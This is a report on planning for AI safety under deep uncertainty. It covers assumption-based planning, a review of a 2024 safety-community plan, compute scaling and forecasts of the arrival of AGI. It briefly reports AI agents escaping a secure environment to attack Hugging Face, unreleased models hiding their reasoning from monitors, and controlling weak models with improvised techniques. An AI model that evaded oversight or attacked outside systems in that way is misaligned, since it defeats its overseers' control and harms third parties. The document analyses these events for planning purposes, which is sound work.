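# Strategic planning for AI safety under uncertainty about scaling, regulation and geopolitics

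## What planning under deep uncertainty means for AI safety

A plan for AI safety sets out how a group of people intends to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control over systems more capable than people. It has a goal, actions, actors to carry them out, and resources such as money, staff, computing power, legal authority and time. It also has conditions for success, which are facts about the world that must hold for the actions to reach the goal. Planners can easily write at length about goals and actions but leave out the conditions. If a condition does not hold, the plan can fail even when everyone does their job properly.

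The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three members of the US House of Representatives, has all of these parts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. For the bill to succeed, Congress has to pass it, and its main measures have to take effect before the models that matter most arrive. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

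Developers, governments and research groups all write such plans. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Governments write laws and also act case by case. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model. Research groups write plans for other people to carry out, such as the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

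Funders also matter because they decide which of these groups can afford to exist. The developer Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *AISN #86*, from the Center for AI Safety, claims that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field. The Center was leading a public campaign against the company at the time, so the claim needs some caution. But if it is even half right, many independent plans depend on one developer's shares keeping their value and its founders tolerating criticism, and few of those plans are likely to list this condition.

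### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Planners use "risk" narrowly, for cases in which they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A car insurer cannot tell which customers will crash this year, but it can set prices from decades of claims.

Under ordinary uncertainty, people lack a reliable figure but agree well enough on how a system works to make an estimate and improve it. A company building a new type of data centre cannot look up how late it will open, but it can ask its engineers for a range, agree with them on the likely causes of delay, and narrow the range during construction.

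Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the probabilities of outcomes, the model that links actions to outcomes, or how to value the outcomes. All three arguably apply to the course of AI up to 2030. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points to OECD scenarios that range from a plateau to faster progress than today's. The OECD gave them no probabilities and held that current evidence could not rule any of them out. Forecasters who do give probabilities disagree widely. The link between actions and outcomes is also in doubt, because there is still little evidence on whether developers' safety frameworks work in practice. On values, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes a dispute among the leading companies that more data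 would not settle, over how much authority people should eventually hand to AI systems.

A planner can give a numerical estimate for anything, but if the whole plan depends on that estimate, anyone who rejects the estimate has reason to reject the plan.

### Predict, then act, or monitor and adapt

Planners usually use expert knowledge to predict and then act. Experts produce their best forecast, planners pick the action that does best if the forecast comes true, and an organisation carries it out. This works very well for the car insurer. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty this approach can damage both the decision and public trust in the experts. He prefers to work with several models at once, expect surprises and learn from them, and look for robust solutions together with the people affected. Robust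 Decision Making, which compares strategies over many possible futures, is one formal version of this. Planners who monitor and adapt choose first steps that do tolerably well in most of the futures they can think of, and decide beforehand which observations would make them change course.

Britain's preparation for a pandemic shows what can go wrong when planners rely on a single forecast. The *Module 1 report* of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 (Hallett, 2024) found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Before 2020 the government's risk assessments had two "reasonable worst case" scenarios for infectious disease. The 2019 edition put deaths at 820,000 for an influenza pandemic and 200 for a new disease other than influenza.

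Officials took the figure of 200 from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, although the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that such an event was likely but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The experts had described something close to deep uncertainty, and the assessment turned their advice into a small number. It was also easy to overlook that the influenza deaths assumed no countermeasures, while the 200 assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Nobody worked through a scenario in which a new disease reached pandemic scale and needed contact tracing as a first step.

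Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and no government updated it before Covid-19 arrived. The strategy said it would almost certainly be impossible to stop a new virus in its country of origin or at the border. The plan was therefore to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that this doctrine was a bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a document he inherited, though he had also been responsible for it since 2018. Still, his point is a good one. A plan can rest on beliefs about what action can achieve as well as beliefs about what will happen, and being wrong about what action can achieve may do more damage.

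The officials' choices can be defended. Their forecast was reasonable, because experts across the Western world called influenza the greatest threat of its kind, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat behind the risk assessments, told the inquiry that no government can plan for everything. She aimed to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly when needed, and she said her staff lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios.

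That sounds like monitoring and adapting, and the 2011 strategy listed flexibility among its principles. But a government needs existing capabilities to adapt. Britain had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could scale up in a pandemic, because it would not have relied on one in the scenario it planned for.

Some allowance for hindsight is fair, since an inquiry held after the event can look for the scenario that occurred. But in 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, recorded unease that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction, and SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. The case is good evidence that a plan built around one forecast can fail badly, but weaker evidence that the alternative would have done better, since Britain did not really try it.

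### Scaling, regulation and geopolitics

Most assumptions behind AI safety plans concern frontier scaling, regulation or geopolitics. Frontier scaling is the growth in the computing power, data and money that go into the most capable AI systems, and the gains in ability that follow. A developer that plans to finish its safety research before its models can do its researchers' work is assuming that scaling will be slow enough to allow this. A plan for outside auditors to inspect dangerous models depends on rules that give them access and remain in force after the next election. A plan for the United States and China to slow down together depends on the two governments being at peace and still talking.

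These assumptions affect one another. A war around Taiwan, where factories produce most of the world's advanced chips, could cut the supply and slow scaling everywhere. A dispute well short of war can also threaten that supply. The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Washington tightened its curbs on chip technology in November 2026 and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could reimpose controls on rare earths, and its suspension of a ban on selling antimony and the semiconductor materials gallium and germanium to the United States was about to expire.

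An AI incident can also prompt new legislation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly secure internal environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that members of Congress demanded urgent action. By early December there were three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and Hashim and colleagues describe a shift within a few months from vague statements to concrete text. The attack was not the only cause, since a spy scandal around the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a scare over encryption had also angered or alarmed Washington by then.

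Scaling can also move faster than the law. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and by late November its newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act is about four times that long.

These links make it more likely that a plan's assumptions all fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs three assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and all three fail only once in a thousand cases. Now suppose instead that they can fail only together, from a single cause such as a war. All three then hold more often, 90% of the time, but the chance that all three fail rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. A fallback for one failed assumption is of little use in that case if it depends on the other two.

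### Where AI stood at the end of 2026

In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in early December, and thought it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Thezvi also reported, in *AI #196*, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and that Anthropic then cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. After disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

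Public models may be a poor guide to how capable the most advanced models are. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that unreleased models are far more capable than public ones, and that some of the unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. These accounts come from inside the companies, and outsiders cannot easily check them. AI systems were not yet developing their successors without people, although Anthropic put Claude's share of its newly merged code at more than 80% as early as May.

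Rules in the United States were tightening, mostly without new statutes, as none of the three bills had passed. The White House's SI Force (SI stands for "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for advanced AI) had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and four advocacy groups had sued five AI companies over the danger of losing control of their systems. Internationally, the United Nations was urging a common framework, but President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

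Trump and Xi Jinping were on friendly terms, but tensions between their governments remained. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year, under a trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover testing models before release, and spoke of a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit he said that both presidents wanted humans involved in every military decision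 that uses AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Much of this is one official's account of what the two sides intend, so a plan that needs enforceable limits could not yet rely on it.

### The order of the work

Planning under deep uncertainty starts with identifying the assumptions a plan depends on, including unwritten ones, and testing each against the evidence. Some will turn out to be safe enough, and planners build scenarios around the doubtful ones. A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, used to test a plan rather than to forecast. Planners who start with scenarios instead may write a vivid story that misses the plan's weak points.

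It makes sense to choose a strategy only after that, because a strategy that looks best in the expected future may do very badly in others. Planners then monitor for warning signs, having decided in advance what those signs are and how to respond to them. When they revise the strategy, they go back and look for assumptions that the new version has introduced.

Settling the responses early is partly a way to avoid what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in weak measures if they act too soon or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. Xavier proposes that public bodies write if-then rules, under which certain capabilities or incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. He also proposes that these bodies review their arrangements every three or six months. He has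 not tested the scheme, and a six-month cycle looks slow compared with the pace of releases in 2026. The automatic rules would have to cover whatever happens between reviews, which they can do only if the people who must respond already have the staff and legal power to act.

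## Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

The US Army used to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. This was reasonable during the Cold War but much less so after the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an alternative that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the Army. Planners take an existing plan, identify what its makers took for granted, and prepare for some of those assumptions to be wrong.

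### The five steps

Planners first list the plan's assumptions, meaning every assertion about the future that the plan depends on. They include assertions that everyone regards as facts, because a judgment mistaken for a fact can cause the worst disruption. They then mark the assumptions whose failure would force a major change in the plan. The 1993 report called these "important". Dewar's 2002 book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed them "load-bearing", which is less likely to mislead. For example, the Army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing for it, but that assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army would not have had to change its operations if it once fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the whole doctrine would have been in trouble if they had stopped working.

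The second step is to find the vulnerable assumptions. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it before the planning horizon, the furthest date the planners consider. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable, since anything can change eventually. Planners have to consider what could happen rather than guess what will. To encourage this, the RAND team asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions included whether the United States was still the world's policeman and whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. From these questions, the team identified changes the experts thought possible and matched them to the assumptions they would break.

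Unlikely changes belong on the list too. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could think of several ways this might end, such as a Soviet invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave, or the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The last would not have looked the most plausible, but it is what happened.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that the assumption is weakening. Planners take shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, you have a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

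Hedging takes the most work, because planners have to imagine a world in which the assumption has failed and make a new plan for it. For example, when the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, its planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union that sold cheap gas to Europe. Shell responded by cutting the platform's cost, and it also declined to buy other oil companies at premium prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier.

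Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone facing a wild animal, who should stand firm and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. A safety group might have a similar problem if it prepared openly for developers to break their promises, since that could make the promises easier to break.

Few organisations can take every action at once. Planners therefore ask how soon an assumption could fail, whether they would see the failure coming, and how long the action that addresses it would need to take effect. An action can wait if the warning would leave enough time for it, or if it would work quickly even after the assumption failed. Otherwise it is a candidate for starting now. Many actions in AI safety probably have to start now, since passing laws and training inspectors takes longer than developing new models.

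### How to find unstated assumptions

The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine, 15 that the Army's planners had stated and eight that they had not. Looking back at the examples they published, Dewar and colleagues judged that only the unstated assumptions were arguably load-bearing.

One way to find the assumptions a plan depends on is to ask of each action what would make it pointless. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is pointless if nobody with the power to stop its release would act on a bad result, so anyone whose plan relies on testing is assuming that somebody would. The RAND team worked in reverse, asking what must be true of the world for an action to be the right choice.

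Asking what planners must believe works best where they gave something up. For example, an army that favours attack over defence must believe something about its enemies, but it could want excellent soldiers whatever it believed. The team once tried the method on a ranked list of everything the Army might want to modernise, with no limit on cost, and learned very little. An AI safety agenda that recommends more of everything would be just as hard to test this way.

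Outsiders can often see assumptions that the planners cannot. Dewar suggests showing them a list and saying it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tempts people to add a missing one. He also warns that plans create new assumptions. For example, a manufacturer may rebuild its factory to compete with a cheaper rival, and borrow so much that it needs interest rates to stay stable for three years. Nobody is monitoring interest rates, because they had nothing to do with the original threat.

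Some assumptions go unstated because people would rather not discuss them. The Army's draft doctrine took for granted that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. Dewar and colleagues advise an organisation to review such an assumption, in private if necessary, even if it chooses not to publish it.

It is hard to show that these methods work. The RAND team conceded that nobody can prove the value of a planning method in the short term, and relied on whether planners found it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer that appeared to be planning for an endless economic boom. His team pointed this out in late 2000, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. He says the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised, which is a modest result. The main argument for the method is that listing assumptions is less trouble than discovering them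 by accident.

### The safety community's plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, describes the AI safety community's plan as of mid-2024, so we can try the method on a real plan. The author reconstructed it quickly and from memory in April 2026. The same author had helped write the original post on responsible scaling policies, in which developers promise to halt if their models become too dangerous for their safeguards.

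Under the plan, the community would first gain time, mainly through voluntary commitments from developers to pause under stated conditions. It would then get useful work from AI systems that could double or triple the pace of research but were still weak enough to control with improvised safety techniques. Finally, people would turn that work into technical and policy solutions for much more capable systems. The author thinks this final stage received the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it".

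One of the plan's four main assumptions was that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for conditional promises that could lead to a pause once the danger was real. The author now thinks that promises made by single companies are unlikely to hold. The second part of *Have we already lost?* reports that many of the policies that followed Anthropic's were much less strict, and that many did not mention withdrawing a model. xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026, and even Anthropic had loosened its original policy. The Trump administration had also opposed or revoked many measures that the author had counted as progress.

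This verdict is fairly credible because the author was judging an idea they had helped to launch, but it mostly concerns voluntary promises by companies. The bills that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July suggest that the political will may have come late, and in a different form than the planners expected.

The planners also assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, without help from AI. This assumption has held up well. The author reports that none of the ambitious research programmes has produced a major success, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. AI has also progressed so fast that the author cannot rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. The series rightly presents both as grounds for pessimism,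 but they support this assumption, since the plan was designed for a world in which unaided research was too slow. The faster pace does make the plan's first stage harder, because there is more time to gain.

The author is more hopeful about a third assumption, that researchers could get a lot of useful work out of fairly weak systems, even with techniques that would not work on stronger ones. As of April, models were bad at acting covertly with little prompting, and the written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models was still fairly honest and useful for monitoring. The author had seen no attempts by models to sabotage a developer's work. The attack on Hugging Face came three months later, followed by reports that some unreleased models showed signs of hiding their reasoning. Researchers can still get useful work from AI, but the evidence that improvised techniques keep it under control is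 weaker than when the author wrote.

The last assumption was that people could specify the technical problems well enough to hand them to AI systems, even if those systems worked well only on tasks with easily checked answers. The author's later reasons for pessimism and optimism do not address this assumption directly. It is unclear whether anyone can state the alignment problem precisely enough to hand it over. The plan's final stage also had the least work behind it, so this assumption may be the plan's weakest point.

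The author's complaints also point to conditions that the four assumptions omit or barely cover. One is a tolerant government in Washington. A planner who asked in mid-2024 what would make work on national regulation pointless could have pointed to that November's election. Another is the community's independence. The author estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and claims that the community does not really exist independently of the company. One reader called this an exaggeration, citing the many safety organisations elsewhere. Another thought a milder version was plausible for technical work but false for governance.

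The third part of *Have we already lost?* nonetheless answers no. The author points out that most people in AI do not want to die, that the American public distrusts the technology (mainly over jobs and electricity), and that most government institutes and company safety teams have survived. Fast progress has also made the dangers more concrete. For example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could help people exploit software weaknesses. The author also expects European governments to act more independently of Washington. A reader asked how a European leader could slow down Anthropic, then suggested that the Netherlands could refuse to supply the equipment Taiwan needs to make chips.

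The author of the series also sees Anthropic's success as a reason for hope. In 2024 many people doubted that the company could keep up, but by 2026 its models were competitive with OpenAI's even though it had less computing power. This makes a fallback from the 2024 plan more plausible, in which a careful developer gets months ahead of its rivals and uses the lead to work on safety. The planners had preferred not to rely on this fallback, which also requires Anthropic to use its lead well. Elsewhere in the series, the author worries that the company could be wrong on key questions, or that profit and status could distort its reasoning.

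One reader objected that the 2024 plan was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and not the plan of the whole field. The reader added that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had put much of its work into making other plans possible. If the reader is right, the failure of the 2024 plan sets the field back less than the series implies. How much less depends on whether the other plans need the same conditions.

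### The arithmetic of conditions

Suppose a plan needs eight conditions to hold, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they are independent, the plan works with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so it is more likely to fail than succeed even though each condition is likely to hold.

If nobody knows how the eight conditions are related, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Each condition fails in 10% of possible futures. If no two of them ever fail together, at least one fails in 80% of futures, and the plan works in the other 20%. If they always fail together, the plan fails in only 10% of futures and works in 90%.

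A backup can help a great deal. A route that depends on eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, works about 43% of the time. With two independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.43)², or about 68%. If the routes share one condition, the chance is 0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.9⁷)²], or about 66%, because the shared condition must hold and at least one route must also meet its other seven.

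| Arrangement, with every condition at 90% and independent | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| One route | 43% |
| Two routes, no shared conditions | 68% |
| Two routes, one shared condition | 66% |
| Two routes, four shared conditions | 58% |
| Two routes, seven shared conditions | 47% |

Sharing a single reliable condition lowers the overall chance of success very little, so planners need not reject a backup just because it overlaps with the main plan. A weak shared condition lowers it much more. If the shared condition has only a 50% chance of holding, the two routes together work about 36% of the time, and adding more backups that need it can't raise the total above 50%. Funding from Anthropic's founders could be a condition of this kind for many independent safety groups.

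Simple backups also help more than elaborate ones. A simpler backup with only four conditions, all independent of the main plan's, would raise the chance that at least one plan succeeds to about 80%.

Assumption-Based Planning is difficult to apply when several assumptions can fail together. Dewar and colleagues recommend examining failed assumptions one at a time, because eight assumptions can fail in 255 combinations, too many for any planning staff to study. They allow exceptions where a combination clearly matters. Such exceptions are likely to be common in AI safety, since a war or a major incident could break several assumptions at once. A workable compromise is to group the assumptions by what could break them and examine each group as a single failure.

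Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's conditions is easy to abuse. A critic can split one 90% condition into three, give each of them 90%, and lower the combined probability to 73% without learning anything about the world. Each estimate should also be the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones have held, which may be higher than its chance on its own. These cautions apply to critics who have treated Google's published safety plan as a chain of conditions.

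### Common errors

People tend to list the assumptions they are comfortable discussing. A group that depends on Anthropic's founders for money will find it easier to write that progress might speed up than that its funders might be wrong. The best remedy is to have an outsider with nothing to lose review the list before it is final.

Planners also mistake goals for assumptions. The RAND team was mainly interested in facts that the Army had little or no control over. In the 2024 plan, the belief that "we can develop techniques" for getting useful work from AI partly describes the job to be done. Calling it an assumption makes the hardest task look like background. It helps to separate the goal of developing the techniques from the assumption that improvised techniques can be good enough for models of the required strength.

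Finally, many organisations never go back to the list. Dewar observes that success can make this worse, because the assumptions behind a successful plan become part of the organisation's routines and culture until nobody can question them. Dewar and colleagues carry the list into each planning cycle, where it tends to grow. For AI safety the cycle has to be short. The review of the 2024 plan came almost two years later, and the attack on Hugging Face cast doubt on one of its more hopeful judgments within three months.

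## Testing the assumption that frontier scaling continues

Many AI safety plans assume that frontier scaling will continue at roughly its recent pace. This assumption combines four claims: developers will keep getting more computing power ("compute"), data and money; models will become more capable as those inputs grow; progress will depend on very large training runs, in which a developer trains a single model for months; and only a few developers will stay at the frontier. Each claim can fail while the others hold, and few plans need all four. For example, a law that covers only models above a training-compute threshold depends on large training runs remaining important, but it could still work if growth slowed.

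### Compute, power and money

Most public figures on scaling come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, data centres and models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. The supply of new chips is now growing more slowly than that. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for one training run would double every year, which can't last. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown in chip supply, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

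The leading developers can delay this limit by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. According to testimony by OpenAI's president, its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times the bill for the year before. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by then would mean 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

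Power and construction also limit growth, but planners can foresee these limits. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 must already be under construction. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. There is less evidence on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips (how fast they can move data) had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year as of March 2026. That growth shows no sign of a shortage up to then, but it is weak evidence about future supply.

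Limits on training time and text may slow scaling sooner. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If nothing replaced this source of growth, a fivefold annual increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for RAND, cites an estimate that developers may use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Nobody knows how well AI-written text can replace it.

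Funding is probably the input most likely to fall short suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow or use their savings, so growth depends more on what lenders and shareholders believe about AI. Epoch AI thinks the main trends can continue through 2030. That seems plausible for the next year or two, given what is already under construction, but planners who rely on fivefold growth until 2030 are assuming a lot.

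### Whether ability keeps rising

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained six points a year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Sarma and colleagues report that the task length at which models succeed half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and may now be doubling faster. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached an 80% success rate on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours, but METR's tests are becoming too short for the strongest models.

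High scores do not always mean useful ability. Developers can tune a model to a test, and test questions can leak into its training data. Sarma and colleagues also describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sales are some evidence that the gains are real. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reports that the leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The update acknowledges that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much compute a company reserves for customers.

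The model assumes that ability rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and that better software adds more. Under that assumption, if compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, progress would continue, but compute would add about 43% fewer points each year.

### Whether progress needs very large training runs

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, this seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

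Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text (pre-training), then train it further on particular tasks (post-training). Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training much more effective. In Epoch's rounded example, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

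OpenAI could have used the new techniques on a larger model, but this would have taken more experiments and training data, and it was under pressure from rivals. Epoch AI expected the compute savings to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further growth would then cost as much as scaling up the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's index in September 2026, but outsiders cannot infer from a high score how much compute went into training it.

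GPT-5's final training run was cheaper than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Frontier developers still need a great deal of compute, and the final training run is a poor measure of their total need.

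This matters most for rules that apply above a threshold of training compute. In Epoch's example, a law covering every model that cost more than $100 million to train would apply to the older model, which would cost $202 million, but not to the newer one, which would perform equally well for $22 million. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude for this reason, and add that developers can game them and often keep the figures secret. A threshold based on a company's total spending on research compute would be harder to avoid, though regulators would need access to its accounts.

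Chip export controls hold up better, because they limit the compute available for experiments as well as for final runs. They would weaken if rivals learned to match frontier models with much less compute overall. More efficient use of chips also weakens them, because a country with a fixed stock of chips can run more agents each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the underlying compute grew 2.6 times.

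### Whether only a few developers stay in front

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At 14 points a year, that gap is less than two months of progress. If the index is a fair guide, a careful developer that planned to use its lead to work on safety would have very little time to do so.

Other developers are not far behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts the general gap between American and Chinese models at about four months on Epoch's index, but says the real gap is probably larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which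 seemed doubtful.

It therefore seems true that few developers can reach the frontier, but that does not mean few people will have dangerous abilities. If the cyber gap holds, safeguards in closed models give everyone else about six months to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. A plan that relies on a few companies to refuse harmful requests needs other protections after that.

### Why forecasters disagree

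Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people, differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
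| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI, less strictly defined | About 2033 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI that can replace a leading developer's programmers | 60% likely by January 2030 |

The researchers' answers to one survey differed by 69 years depending on how it described the goal. Questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, need a result that someone can check, which tends to make the goal easier to reach.

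Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its expert panel about a demanding standard. A commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if so. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), although medians from a group can't be combined exactly. The corresponding median date from superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term questions, was 2047.

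The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This could arrive long before AI can do every office job. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its dates are therefore not predictions of what will happen, which matters for anyone planning to slow AI down.

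Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, shows how three guesses can produce such a date. He estimates that AI makes programmers at leading developers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would correspond to the Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 (twice as fast) to 19 (twenty times as fast). That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which from August 2026 leads to spring 2028.

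The first guess is hard to check. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. If we start from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower limit, and keep the other guesses the same, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Disagreement about the current speed-up can therefore move the forecast by two years.

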